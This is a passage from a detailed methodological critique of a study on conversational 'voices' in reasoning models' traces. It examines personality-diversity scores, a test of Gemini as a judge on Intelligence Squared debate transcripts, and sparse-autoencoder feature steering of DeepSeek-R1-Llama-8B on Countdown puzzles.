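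The ten-word method probably also explains why one passage of this trace appears twice. DeepSeek-R1 begins two sentences with the same ten words, "Alternatively, we can use: 'I threw my hatred into the", and ends the first with "fire" and the second with "roaring fire". The turn that should have contained only the second sentence became a long block assigned to the voice that writes drafts, and it repeated text that Gemini had already divided among five voices.

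This mistake makes the printed example confusing but does not affect the diversity results. Both diversity formulas use only the profiles from the first prompt, so neither depends on where the turns begin and end.

### Diversity in the two model pairs

The table gives the differences in diversity within each pair, with 95% confidence intervals. The personality figures are points on the five-point scale. Expertise has its own scale, so its figures can't be compared with the others.

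| Diversity in | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.103 (0.075 to 0.131) | 0.253 (0.223 to 0.282) |
| Agreeableness | 0.297 (0.271 to 0.323) | 0.490 (0.462 to 0.519) |
| Conscientiousness | −0.291 (−0.317 to −0.265) | −0.402 (−0.435 to −0.369) |
| Neuroticism | 0.567 (0.542 to 0.592) | 0.825 (0.797 to 0.852) |
| Openness | 0.110 (0.083 to 0.137) | 0.268 (0.238 to 0.298) |
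| Expertise | 0.179 (0.161 to 0.196) | 0.250 (0.231 to 0.269) |

The pattern is the same in both pairs, and the intervals are narrow. The largest difference is in neuroticism, where the standard deviation increases by 0.567. When a trace has two voices, the standard deviation is half the gap between their scores, so this increase means a gap about 1.1 points wider. Moving one voice's answers to both neuroticism items one step further from the other voice's would widen the gap by nearly that much.

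Kim and colleagues interpret the large differences in agreeableness and neuroticism as a sign that the voices in reasoning models challenge one another more. The questionnaire items suggest a simpler explanation, since "tends to find fault with others" fits a passage of corrections and "gets nervous easily" fits a passage of hedges. If Gemini assigns the corrections to one voice and the hedges to another, the voices' scores on both traits will differ. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write many more hedges and corrections than their counterparts, so the personality scores could reflect the same habits as the earlier counts.

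By contrast, diversity in conscientiousness is lower in the reasoning models. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the voices are all similarly engaged and dutiful, and remark in their discussion that most were "surprisingly disciplined and hard-working". Nearly any voice in a long, careful solution would score high for thoroughness, which leaves little room for variation. The chemistry trace is an exception, with slightly more diversity in conscientiousness (1.11) than in agreeableness (1.10).

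The adjustment for the number of voices could have distorted these figures. The paper does not specify the form of the adjustment, and a straight-line one would fit poorly. In the example of voices drawn from one pool, going from one voice to two adds half of the pool's variance, while going from two to five adds only three tenths. The resulting error could favour either model, depending on how many voices each model's traces contain.

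But a trace has the same number of voices for all five traits, so a poor adjustment for that number should push all five results in roughly the same direction. It would not easily explain why diversity is higher in neuroticism and lower in conscientiousness. That contrast probably reflects a real difference in the profiles Gemini wrote.

The researchers also compare the pattern with studies of human teams, which they say found that teams do better when their members vary in extraversion and neuroticism, and worse when they vary in conscientiousness. The pattern matches these findings well for neuroticism and conscientiousness but less well for extraversion, which has the smallest of the five personality differences in both pairs. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* names neuroticism and openness as high-variance traits in its summary, although agreeableness differs much more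 than openness does.

These comparisons also do not test whether diversity helps a model reason. The structural equation model of accuracy includes the conversational behaviours and Bales roles but neither measure of diversity. A direct test would check whether, on similar problems, traces with more varied voices end in the right answer more often, just as a team study can compare the performance of teams with different mixes of people.

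### Whether a personality test can apply to text

Researchers have used personality tests on language models in several ways, and objections to one use do not always apply to another. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) distinguishes a model's own personality from one that a prompt tells it to adopt, and questionnaire results from analysis of the text a model writes. Gemini's task mixes these approaches, because Gemini inferred a personality from another model's text, adopted it, and then filled in a questionnaire as that personality.

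*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) raises a strong objection to asking DeepSeek-R1 whether it gets nervous and treating the reply as a fact about how it behaves. The objection is weaker against Kim and colleagues, who started from reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 had written. Their method is closer to having an acquaintance rate someone's personality, which psychologists also do.

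An acquaintance has usually seen someone whose personality they are rating in many situations, but Gemini had only one trace about one problem. Many of the items concern general tendencies. A few lines of chemistry may contain evidence of doubt, but they hardly show whether a voice "gets nervous easily".

*FATE-5* (2026), a paper on controlling the personality a model expresses, treats standardised questionnaires as an important tool for studying language models. It cites earlier work to argue for using several questionnaires and question formats, because results from a single questionnaire may depend on its wording. Kim and colleagues used one questionnaire with two items per trait, so one odd answer, such as the one about artistic interests, makes up half of a trait's score.

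The study also does not report a second rater's personality scores for any of the traces. The debate test checked Gemini's judgements about speakers and expertise, but not about personality. Only one other kind of measurement supports the personality scores, and it does so indirectly, by showing that DeepSeek-R1's traces activate a wider range of personality-related features inside a smaller model.

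A blind rating would be an easy check. The researchers could give another judge only the segments assigned to the Visualizer/Builder, without the voice's name or profile, and see whether that judge also chose the maximum score for neuroticism. Agreement would show that the impression of neuroticism comes from the passages and not from the characters Gemini had just invented.

Even then, the scores would describe the tone of some passages, whereas a personality trait is supposed to last. Psychologists can check whether a trait lasts by giving a person the same questionnaire a month later. But Gemini identified a new set of voices for every trace, and nothing links the Critical Verifier in one chemistry problem to a similar voice in the next.

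## Testing the judge on human debates

Kim and colleagues tested their judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, on transcripts of human debates because these record who said what. Reasoning traces have no such record to check the judge's answers against, since a single model writes the whole trace. The researchers took 1,196 conversations with two to eight participants, removed the speaker labels and joined each conversation into one block of text. Gemini then had to work out how many people were speaking and where each one spoke. This test is the study's main evidence that Gemini can tell voices apart.

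### The Intelligence Squared debates

The conversations come from the Intelligence Squared Debates Corpus, which Zhang, Kumar and colleagues compiled from a public debate series for *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (2016). They used it to study how ideas pass between opponents and which side wins over the audience.

The corpus covers 108 debates held in the United States between September 2006 and September 2015, on subjects from foreign policy to organic food. In each debate, two teams of two or three experts argue for and against a motion, with a moderator. Each debater opens with a seven-minute speech. About half an hour of discussion follows, with questions from the moderator and the audience, and each debater then has two minutes to close. The two teams speak an average of 12,801 words in 117 turns per debate.

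A complete debate has at least four debaters and a moderator, so the conversations with two or three speakers must be excerpts. There are about eleven conversations for every debate in the corpus. In describing the test, the researchers do not explain how they cut the debates. If they divided them into equal pieces, each would contain a little over 1,150 words from the debaters, in ten or eleven turns.

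### Matching voices to speakers

Gemini returns numbered voices, not names, so a program has to decide which voice stands for which speaker before it can score the answer. Kim and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one matching between two lists. Here, the best matching is the one that assigns the most words to the right person. (Strictly, the researchers counted tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

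Suppose that Ana speaks 60 words of a 100-word exchange and Ben speaks 40, and that the judge finds three voices.

| | Ana's words | Ben's words |
|---|---|---|
| Voice 1 | 35 | 5 |
| Voice 2 | 5 | 33 |
| Voice 3 | 20 | 2 |

The best pairing is voice 1 with Ana and voice 2 with Ben. It gets 35 + 33 = 68 words right, so the accuracy is 68%. Pairing voice 3 with Ana instead would get only 53 right. With so few voices, every pairing can be checked by hand, but eight voices and eight speakers can be paired in 40,320 ways. The algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all.

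Nearly all of voice 3's 22 words are Ana's, but Ana is already matched to voice 1, so all 22 count as wrong. If the judge had recognised voices 1 and 3 as the same person, its accuracy would have been 88%. The measure therefore penalises a judge for splitting one person into several voices, which is the mistake that would matter most in a reasoning trace.

### How well Gemini did

Spearman's correlation, in the table below, measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

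| What Gemini had to recover | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of speakers | Spearman .86 (95% interval .84 to .87) |
| Number of turns | Spearman .89 (.88 to .90) |
| Who said each word, with two speakers | 82% correct |
| Who said each word, with three speakers | 76% correct |
| Who said each word, with four speakers | 69% correct |
| Who said each word, weighted average | 73% correct |
| Diversity of expertise, compared with the speakers' biographies | Spearman .55 (.51 to .59) |

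These are good results for unlabeled text. They also limit how much Gemini could have split single speakers into several voices. Words assigned to surplus voices always count as wrong, so in the two-speaker conversations those voices can have held at most 18% of the words on average. If Gemini had routinely divided each debater into two equal voices, its accuracy would have been about 50%. Debaters also say "but" and "actually", which the persona prompt lists as signs of a new perspective, and Gemini evidently did not start a new voice each time.

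The 82% score is harder to interpret without knowing how evenly the two speakers shared the conversation. If one of them spoke 80% of the words, a judge that assigned the whole text to one voice would score 80%. This corpus could easily contain such excerpts, for example when a moderator briefly introduces a seven-minute speech. Kim and colleagues compare Gemini with a random baseline, which it beats comfortably for every number of speakers. Assigning every word to the most talkative speaker would have been a tougher baseline.

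The paper describes the weighted average of 73% in two ways. In the main text and methods, the weights come from the number of voices Gemini found in the models' reasoning traces, so the accuracy for three speakers counts for more if three-voice traces are common. The figure caption describes 73% as the weighted accuracy "across all conversations", which suggests an average over the debates themselves. The number fits either description, since it lies between the results for three and four speakers. The first description is more likely, because it appears in two passages and the caption may be loosely worded.

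If so, the 73% is a forecast of how accurately Gemini would divide up reasoning traces, assuming that a trace with three voices is as easy to divide as a debate with three people. Nobody can check the forecast directly, because a trace has no true speakers to compare with Gemini's divisions. None of the debates had only one speaker, so the researchers must have left out traces with one voice or assumed a figure for them.

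### What the correlations can hide

The Spearman correlation of .86 shows that Gemini tends to find more speakers in conversations that have more, but not that its counts are right. A judge that found four, six and eight speakers in conversations with two, three and four would have a correlation of 1, because it would put the conversations in the right order. Kim and colleagues plot Gemini's average count for each true number of speakers, which is the right check, but they don't report those averages as numbers.

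*A closer look at the societies of thought paper* estimates from one of the charts that Gemini found an average of 2.9 perspectives in the reasoning models' traces and 1.4 in the others. A judge that inflated every count could still rank the two groups correctly, but the study's claim that a typical DeepSeek-R1 trace contains several voices also requires the counts themselves to be accurate.

Length could also produce some of the correlation. Longer excerpts usually include more speakers and more turns, so a judge that guessed higher for longer texts would estimate both numbers fairly well. This bias would also exaggerate the difference between reasoning models and their counterparts, because reasoning models write much longer traces. Comparing excerpts of equal length would show whether length explains the correlation. The judge's accuracy in matching individual words to speakers is stronger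 evidence, because a text's length doesn't reveal where one speaker stops and another begins.

The result for expertise has a similar weakness. The researchers calculated diversity both from Gemini's descriptions of the voices and from the speakers' real biographies, presumably with the same formula. Measured diversity tends to rise with the number of voices, and Gemini ranks conversations well by number of speakers, so the two figures would correlate to some extent even if its descriptions of expertise were poor. The correlation among conversations with the same number of speakers would be more informative. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* finds this part of the validation "moderately convincing", which seems slightly generous without that check.

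The confidence intervals are probably also too narrow. They match the standard formula for 1,196 independent conversations, but excerpts from the same debate share a topic and many speakers. In the extreme case, with each of the 108 debates counted as one observation, the interval for expertise would widen to about .40 to .67 and the interval for the number of speakers to about .80 to .90. Gemini would still clearly do much better than chance.

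### Clues that a trace does not have

Debaters' wording shows that they are talking to one another. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", which Zhang and colleagues use as their running example, one debater spoke to the other side about "your generation". When the other side appealed to statistics, the reply began "actually, the numbers are showing". That "actually" comes at a real change of speaker, whereas a sentence that DeepSeek-R1 begins with "Actually" follows one written by the same model.

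Debaters also argue the same side of the motion for the whole event, which helps a judge recognise them when they speak again. A voice in a reasoning trace can be less consistent, like the indecisive one in the sentence-rewriting trace.

The segmentation prompt's instructions about moderators and time warnings should also help Gemini count turns in timed debates, where such interruptions are common. If the researchers refined this prompt by looking at Gemini's mistakes on the same debates, the published accuracy would also be somewhat higher than on new material, though the paper does not mention any such tuning.

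Gemini may have seen some of these debates before, too. Zhang and colleagues put their processed transcripts online, and a model trained on much of the web could have learned from a labelled copy. Removing the labels from the test transcripts would not remove that knowledge, which could help Gemini identify the debaters' fields of expertise as well as their words. Debates recorded after Gemini's training would make a cleaner test.

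Another problem is that the persona prompt defines a perspective as a reasoning role, while the test scores Gemini's answer against the number of people speaking. A debater who sets out a problem, works out a figure and then corrects it has played three roles. Under the prompt's definition, Gemini could reasonably report three perspectives, and the test would count two of them as mistakes.

Gemini's high accuracy therefore suggests that when a text contains real people, it tracks those people. A reasoning trace contains no real people, so Gemini has to rely on something else, most likely the roles and the transitional words. The debates do not test how well it does that. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* calls the result "strong validation that they're able to correctly identify perspectives", but the result is strong evidence only for the narrower claim that Gemini can identify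 speakers.

### The missing monologues

Every conversation in the test has at least two speakers, so the test doesn't measure how often Gemini finds several voices in one person's words. Readers need that rate more than any other to interpret a trace.

A medical test has the same gap if doctors have tried it only on patients with the disease. Suppose Gemini finds more than one voice in 95% of real conversations. If it also did so in 5% of monologues, a report of several voices would be 19 times as likely for a conversation as for a monologue, which would make it good evidence of a conversation. If it did so in 70% of monologues, the report would be only about 1.4 times as likely for a conversation, and so would be weak evidence.

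Gemini found a single voice in both annotated DeepSeek-V3 traces, so it does not split every text into several voices. But neither trace contains a retraction. A single voice is harder to recognize when one person hesitates, objects to an idea and starts again, which is how DeepSeek-R1 writes.

The debate series itself could supply a simple control. *Winning on the Merits* (2017) uses 118 of its debates, 84 with two debaters on each side and the rest with three. At one opening speech per debater, that makes 540 speeches, each by one person. Kim and colleagues could have run the persona prompt on speeches like these without collecting new data. Lectures and essays would serve the same purpose. But all of these are prepared, and a speaker who has rehearsed rarely says "wait, that can't be right", so the error rate would probably be lower than on spontaneous texts.

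Think-aloud protocols, transcripts of people talking through a problem, would be a closer match, as they would for the Bales roles. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) describes collecting such recordings from 18 people working on problems from the GeneralThought dataset. To develop annotation prompts, two annotators scored the transcripts for 28 elements of reasoning. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) measures how similar in meaning learners' spoken steps are to the steps a language model wrote for the same point in an exercise. Either set of transcripts would suit a test of the persona prompt.

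The nearest follow-up to the voice analysis does not fill the gap. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had a language model label each paragraph of other models' reasoning with one of eight personas, such as planner, explorer or verifier. They based the personas on a theory of the phases people go through when solving problems, and they state that "polylogue" does not imply separate agents or voices. One person working through a problem could go through all eight phases, so a text can contain several personas and have only one author. They labelled only text from models, so their study does not show what the same labels would look like on a person's reasoning.

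No study appears to have run the single-speaker control. A good version would give people working alone and DeepSeek-R1 the same problems, cut the transcripts and traces to similar lengths, and have Gemini count the voices without knowing which texts came from people. If the human transcripts averaged close to one voice and the traces close to three, the case for a society of thought would be much stronger. If the human transcripts also averaged three, Gemini would be counting something that one person thinking carefully also produces.

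## Looking for conversation inside the model

Kim and colleagues tested whether conversational wording helps a model reach an answer, which counts from finished text cannot show. They looked for a pattern of internal activity tied to conversation, amplified it while a model solved arithmetic puzzles, and checked whether the model's writing and accuracy changed.

The model was DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, not DeepSeek-R1 itself. DeepSeek made this distilled model by training a Llama model, with about an eightieth of DeepSeek-R1's parameters, on text that DeepSeek-R1 had written. It learned to write long traces by imitating that text, without reinforcement learning of its own, so whatever makes it more accurate may not be what makes DeepSeek-R1 accurate.

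### Sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. In DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely means anything because the model uses it to represent many concepts, each of which is spread over many numbers.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to untangle the model's activations. It has many features, each with its own fixed direction (a list of 4,096 numbers), and it learns to rebuild the activations by adding up a few of these features. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalises the use of many features at once.

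Suppose the activations were two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder had three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could combine 3 of the first feature with 4 of the second, or use 5 of the third alone. Both options reproduce the activations exactly, but the penalty is lower for the second because it uses only one feature. Researchers work out what each feature means afterwards from the text that activates it, because this process doesn't assign meanings.

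The study's autoencoder has 32,768 features and takes its input from layer 15, near the middle of the model. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, released it in February 2025, according to the *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b* page on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features. OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* contains three versions. One was trained only on SlimPajama (a general collection of web text), another only on mathematical reasoning, and the third on equal parts of both.

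Kim and colleagues used the autoencoder trained on web text. This let them identify conversation in ordinary writing, independently of the traces they wanted to explain. But the autoencoder wasn't trained on reasoning traces, so its features may describe them poorly.

A study of the full model was possible in principle. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes two autoencoders that the company trained on DeepSeek-R1 and released publicly, though it adds that most independent researchers would find the model difficult to run.

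### Choosing feature 30939

For each feature, Kim and colleagues collected about 50 passages of web text that activated it. A small Google model, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, scored every passage from 0 ("clearly a single-person thought") to 100 ("clearly a conversation or a response to someone"). The share of conversational passages is the feature's conversation ratio.

The researchers kept features with a ratio above 50% that also tended to activate within the first four tokens of a sentence. They then picked feature 30939 from these by hand. It activates on tokens such as "Oh!", and Gemini-2.5-Pro summarised it as "a discourse marker for surprise, realization, or acknowledgment". They chose it because earlier researchers had treated expressions of surprise in human conversation as a sign of shifting perspectives. They do not report how many other features passed the filters, or whether they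 tried steering any of those first.

Feature 30939 has a conversation ratio of 65.7%, placing it in the top 1% of features, although about 300 rank higher. The ratio is based on about 50 passages, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 52% to 77%. The feature activates on only 0.016% of tokens, or about one in 6,250.

About a third of the passages that activate this "conversational" feature were therefore not conversations, as one would expect of a feature for "Oh" and similar words. People say "Oh!" to each other, but they also say it to themselves, such as when they find their keys. The ratio measures how often these words appear in conversations on the web, and a word can serve the same function in other contexts.

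### Steering the model on 1,024 puzzles

Steering means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations as it writes. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* gives the example of Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that became obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge after the company amplified a feature for it. Kim and colleagues used this equation:

h′ = h + s × d

Here h is the list of activations at layer 15 for the current token, d is the direction of feature 30939, and s is the strength. The researchers added s times d to h at every token, and the model continued from the result, h′. A signal that normally appears once in several thousand tokens was therefore always present.

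The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The table shows the results on 1,024 puzzles. Each figure below the first row is the change in instances per trace compared with no steering.

| | Strength −10 | Strength 0 | Strength +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 27.1% | 54.8% |
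| Question-answering | −0.83 | – | +2.20 |
| Perspective shift | −0.97 | – | +1.16 |
| Conflict of perspectives | −1.35 | – | +1.06 |
| Reconciliation | −0.05 | – | +0.42 |
| Verification | −2.30 | – | +5.82 |
| Backtracking | −1.14 | – | +0.88 |
| Subgoal setting | −0.17 | – | +0.62 |
| Backward chaining | −0.35 | – | +0.81 |

With steering at +10, the model solved about 561 puzzles, compared with about 278 without it. All four conversational behaviours and the four cognitive behaviours became more common. Since the researchers changed only the activations, the added direction must have caused both the new style and the higher accuracy.

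The researchers first tried seven strengths, from −15 to +15, and dropped the two extremes because accuracy was lower there. They therefore chose the range partly by its results, but a gap of nearly 28 points is far too large to come from picking the best of a few settings. It is stranger that they had Gemini-2.5-flash-lite grade the answers, since a few lines of code could have done it without error. The grading rule, as they describe it, covers only whether the answer matches the target, although the puzzle also forbids using a number twice.

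The result at −10 is harder to interpret. Feature 30939 is already off at nearly every token, so subtracting its direction mostly pushes the activations to values the feature never produces, rather than removing the feature. The loss of 3.3 points, or about 34 puzzles, is therefore weak evidence of how much the unsteered model relies on the feature. Setting the feature to zero wherever it was active would have been a cleaner test.

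### More conversation or a longer search

Verification changes the most at +10, with nearly six more checks per trace. In Countdown, a check usually compares a result with the target, so each one tends to mark another attempt. The figures for verification and the other cognitive behaviours are not adjusted for trace length, unlike those for the conversational behaviours.

In Countdown, a model that tries more expressions will find more solutions, regardless of its tone. Four numbers have 24 possible orders, each with 64 choices of operations and 5 ways to place the brackets, which makes 7,680 expressions (many of them equivalent).

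The paper's examples for one puzzle, making 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77, show how steering changed the model's output. Unsteered, the model wrote a little over a hundred words and made essentially one attempt. It introduced three numbers that were not on the list, and its final expression equals 127.6. At −10 its response was just as brief, and it miscopied 52 as 54. At +10 it wrote the trace of repeated failures leading up to "Perfect!", which runs to several hundred words even though Kim and colleagues cut a long stretch from the printed version.

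If the unsteered model had a 27.1% chance of solving each puzzle per attempt and could recognise a correct result, two independent attempts would raise its chance to about 47% and three to about 61%. The steered model's 54.8% lies in between. This rough calculation overstates the benefit of retrying, because some puzzles are harder than others and a second attempt at a hard one is likely to fail too. Still, persistence alone, in the form of a few extra attempts per puzzle, might account for most of the gain.

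The opening words of the three traces suggest that steering may simply have returned the model to a style it learned in training. The steered trace begins "Okay, so I have this problem", while the other two begin "To create an equation" and "To achieve the target number". Goodfire found that more than 95% of DeepSeek-R1's English reasoning traces begin with "Okay,". DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B was trained on such traces, so its unsteered answer to this puzzle looks unlike the reasoning it learned to write. A direction that favours "Oh!" at the start of a sentence could plausibly favour "Okay" as well, and the long search may have followed as part of the same style.

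One printed puzzle cannot establish this, but the idea is easy to test. The researchers could start every unsteered trace with "Okay, so" and let the model continue. If accuracy rose to around 50%, the conversational feature would have worked mainly as a switch. Goodfire's work with DeepSeek-R1 also suggests that the opening matters. Steering failed when applied from the first token of a trace and worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about".

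Kim and colleagues tried to separate the routes by which steering raises accuracy. In their structural equation model, 0.066 of the effect runs through the four cognitive behaviours and 0.228 is direct. They take the direct effect as a sign that conversational features help the model explore possible solutions. But the direct effect includes any benefit of longer traces, and they did not measure the conversational behaviours as a route. The LessWrong reader similarly notes that some unknown internal process could produce dialogue and better reasoning independently.

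### Six hundred random features

Pushing a model's activations in any direction might change its answers, so Kim and colleagues compared 300 "conversational" features with 300 "non-conversational" ones, all drawn at random. They steered with each feature on 16 puzzles, at twice the highest activation they had observed for it. The conversational group scored 4.17 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.8.

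Feature 30939's gain was much larger than that of either random group, so it is unlikely that the feature helps just because it disturbs the model. The control gives less support to the claim about conversation, because the groups differ in two respects. Conversational features had to have an above-average ratio and tend to activate near the start of a sentence, whereas non-conversational features only needed a below-average ratio. A feature that acts at the start of sentences can influence whether the model continues with "So" or "Wait", which might explain the 4.17 points even if conversation plays no role.

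The size of the gap also suggests that something particular to feature 30939 matters more than conversation. If conversation were the main cause, other conversational features should give a good part of the benefit, and they give far less. However, a ratio just above average was enough for a feature to be included, so many of the 300 may have had little to do with conversation. The features that passed the same filters as 30939 would have made a fairer comparison group.

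The results for individual features don't settle the question either. A feature with a true accuracy of 27% could, by chance, score anywhere from about 5% to 50% on 16 puzzles. The LessWrong reader writes that the random conversational features increased dialogue as well as accuracy, but Kim and colleagues report only accuracy for them. Counting the conversational behaviours in those traces would show whether the features that made the model more conversational also made it more accurate.

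### Coverage and entropy

In the reasoning traces, Gemini had identified more varied voices in reasoning models. Kim and colleagues also used the autoencoder to test whether steering the model toward surprise would activate a wider range of features related to personality and expertise.

Reading 32,768 features by hand is impractical, so the researchers relied on short descriptions from Neuronpedia, which GPT-4o-mini had written based on the text that activated each feature most. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite scored every description from 0 to 100 for its relevance to personality traits, and again for its relevance to expertise. Using a threshold of 50, the researchers labelled 5,455 features as personality-related and 15,436, almost half the total, as expertise-related. The criteria in the expertise prompt included "specialized terminology and concepts", which covers much of what people write about.

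Coverage is the number of different features in a group that activate at least once in a trace. Entropy measures how evenly the activity is spread. If p is a feature's share of all the activity in its group, the usual formula is:

H = −Σ p × log(p)

The paper's formula has the same form, but it uses the number of tokens that activated each feature where it should use the feature's share. Two invented traces, each with four active features, show the difference.

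| | Tokens per feature | Shares | Entropy from shares | Result from raw counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even trace | 5, 5, 5, 5 | .25, .25, .25, .25 | 1.39 | −32.2 |
| Uneven trace | 17, 1, 1, 1 | .85, .05, .05, .05 | 0.59 | −48.2 |

Coverage is 4 in both cases, while entropy is higher in the even trace, as it should be. The printed formula uses raw counts, which give negative numbers that depend on the trace's length. If the even trace were twice as long, its true entropy would stay at 1.39, but the printed formula would give −92.1.

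The researchers almost certainly calculated entropy from shares rather than raw counts and misprinted the formula. They report that steering at +10 raised entropy by 0.262 for personality features and 0.096 for expertise features, and raw counts would be very unlikely to produce changes that small. If they used natural logarithms, the increases correspond to about 30% and 10% more equally active features. Coverage rose by 316 personality features and 391 expertise features. The researchers controlled for trace length in all four results.

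The allowance for length matters a great deal for coverage, because a long text activates more kinds of feature than a short one. As in the comparison of the model pairs, this allowance depends on an assumed trend if few traces are of similar length. In the printed example, the steered trace is several times longer than the unsteered one.

The steering may also have affected the measurement directly. The researchers added the steering vector at layer 15, the same layer the autoencoder reads. If they recorded activations while steering was on, any feature with a direction close to that of feature 30939 could have activated because of the added vector rather than what the model wrote. Running the finished text through an unsteered model would avoid this problem, but the paper's description fits either procedure.

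Even with perfect measurements, coverage and entropy would show only variety. The abstract refers to "broader conflict between heterogeneous personality- and expertise-related features", but neither number measures conflict, because two features can be active in the same trace without opposing each other.

### DeepSeek-R1's traces in another model

In a further check, Kim and colleagues fed traces from DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Llama models into Llama-3.1-8B-IT and recorded which features of a layer-16 autoencoder became active. DeepSeek-R1's traces had higher coverage and entropy than the others for both personality and expertise features. The researchers see this as agreement between the Gemini-based analysis of the text and the analysis of activations.

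However, the activations come from Llama-3.1-8B-IT as it processes text that another model wrote, and Llama would also produce activations for a human essay. The check is therefore a second way to measure variety in the traces, and it does not examine DeepSeek-R1's own activity. It also covers only one of the two reasoning models, omitting QwQ-32B and its counterpart.

Length is again a problem, because DeepSeek-R1's traces are much longer than DeepSeek-V3's and the paper compares the feature distributions without adjusting for length. The extra text alone would raise coverage. The entropy result is better evidence, because repeating the same kind of text does not raise entropy, but a longer trace also usually moves through more topics, which could raise it.

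### Labels that contradict each other

The supplement lists 16 personality features and 16 expertise features that became more active after steering. Two features appear in both lists with identical figures but incompatible descriptions.

| Feature | Description in the personality list | Description in the expertise list | Ratio before and after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26139 | "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement" | "mathematical concepts related to integers and their properties" | .059, .143 |
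| 14476 | "references to emotional or sensational themes in narratives" | "mentions of quantities and their corresponding units in a numerical or mathematical context" | .046, .109 |

The ratios in each pair of rows are identical, so both rows describe the same measurement. The traces are about adding and dividing numbers, which makes the mathematical descriptions far more believable. Yet Kim and colleagues name both features in the main text as examples of personality features that steering activates. The second set of descriptions may have come from a different autoencoder in which the same feature numbers refer to other features, or the website may have stored two descriptions for each feature. Either way, the error is a reason to doubt the other labels, because readers could not use the lists to detect a wrong description that appeared only once.

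Some labels are doubtful even if the descriptions are accurate. A feature for "words and phrases related to gambling or casino contexts" scored 75 out of 100 for personality, probably because the prompt lists risk-taking as an example of a trait. Features for discussions of literature and references to humanitarian work also count as personality. All three describe topics, which a text can mention without expressing a personality.

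The expertise list has a different weakness. Thirteen of its 16 features concern mathematics or quantities, so they hardly widen the expertise of a model that is solving arithmetic puzzles. The other three concern steps in a logical argument, alternative medicine and automotive engineering. The last two were already fairly active before steering, with ratios of .299 and .269. The lists do not define the ratio, but whatever it means, it is implausible that a model draws on medicine and car design to make 75 from four numbers. These features probably respond to a pattern that web articles on those subjects share with a worked calculation.

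Automatic descriptions are often unreliable in this way. Neuronpedia's page for feature 81 of the same autoencoder describes it as responding to "named entities, such as people and places". The words it makes more likely to come next include "again", "Again" and "novamente" (Portuguese for "again"). The description and the words do not strictly contradict each other, because the effect is weak and a feature can respond to one thing while promoting another. But someone who wanted to steer with this feature would learn more from the promoted words than from the description. Kim and colleagues do not report the equivalent list for feature 30939. If "Wait", "Hmm" and "Okay" were at the top of that list, the case for a switch into DeepSeek-R1's usual style would be much stronger.

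### Features for reasoning and features for words

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features that seem to represent reasoning respond to particular words instead. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They then added to the ordinary text a few of the words that each feature responds to most strongly. Between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active, although the text still contained no reasoning.

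One of the models was the distilled model that Kim and colleagues steered, but this test used a different autoencoder and features from layer 19. In this model, 77 of the 100 features responded to inserted words on one dataset and 59 did on the other.

For features that did not respond, Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each feature detected and to write two kinds of counterexamples: passages without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. None of the 248 features they examined this way met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

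Ma and colleagues also offer an explanation based on the penalty that keeps autoencoders sparse. Suppose passages of reasoning share one cue, such as the word "wait", which adds 1 to the activations in a single direction. The rest of the reasoning varies between passages and is spread over 100 directions, at about 0.1 in each. The two parts are equally large overall, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. If the penalty subtracts 0.3 from every direction and sets anything smaller than 0.3 to zero, the cue shrinks to 0.7 and the rest becomes zero. The resulting feature would separate reasoning from other text very well while representing only the word.

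Their standard is deliberately strict, and they acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features, or that one feature may mix a cue with something deeper. In a small steering test on another model, Gemma-3-12B, amplifying three features left accuracy unchanged in one of six comparisons and lowered it in the other five. But they caution that steering is a poor guide to what a feature represents, because amplifying a feature for "wait" can change how a model writes even if the feature doesn't represent reflection.

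*I Have Covered All the Bases Here* makes a stronger case for such features. The researchers started from vocabulary associated with human reasoning, looked for features active around those words, and found some whose activity matched uncertainty, exploration and reflection. Amplifying them raised performance on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the traces 20.5% longer. As with the Countdown result, the cause of the gain is unclear, because the model also had more text in which to find the answer. Neither that team nor Kim and colleagues appears to have published a reply to Ma and colleagues.

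The criticism applies somewhat differently to Kim and colleagues. Their summary calls feature 30939 a discourse marker, and they never presented it as a reasoning feature, so a response to "Oh!" in any context would not be surprising. The weak step is inferring conversation from that word. Ma and colleagues' two tests could check this inference by inserting "Oh!" into a monologue to see whether the feature activates, and removing such words from a real dialogue to see whether it stays inactive. If both happened, the steering experiment would still show that a push toward expressions of surprise doubled a small model's score on Countdown, but it would no longer be evidence that the model had begun to simulate a conversation.

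## Tracking the behaviours while a model learns

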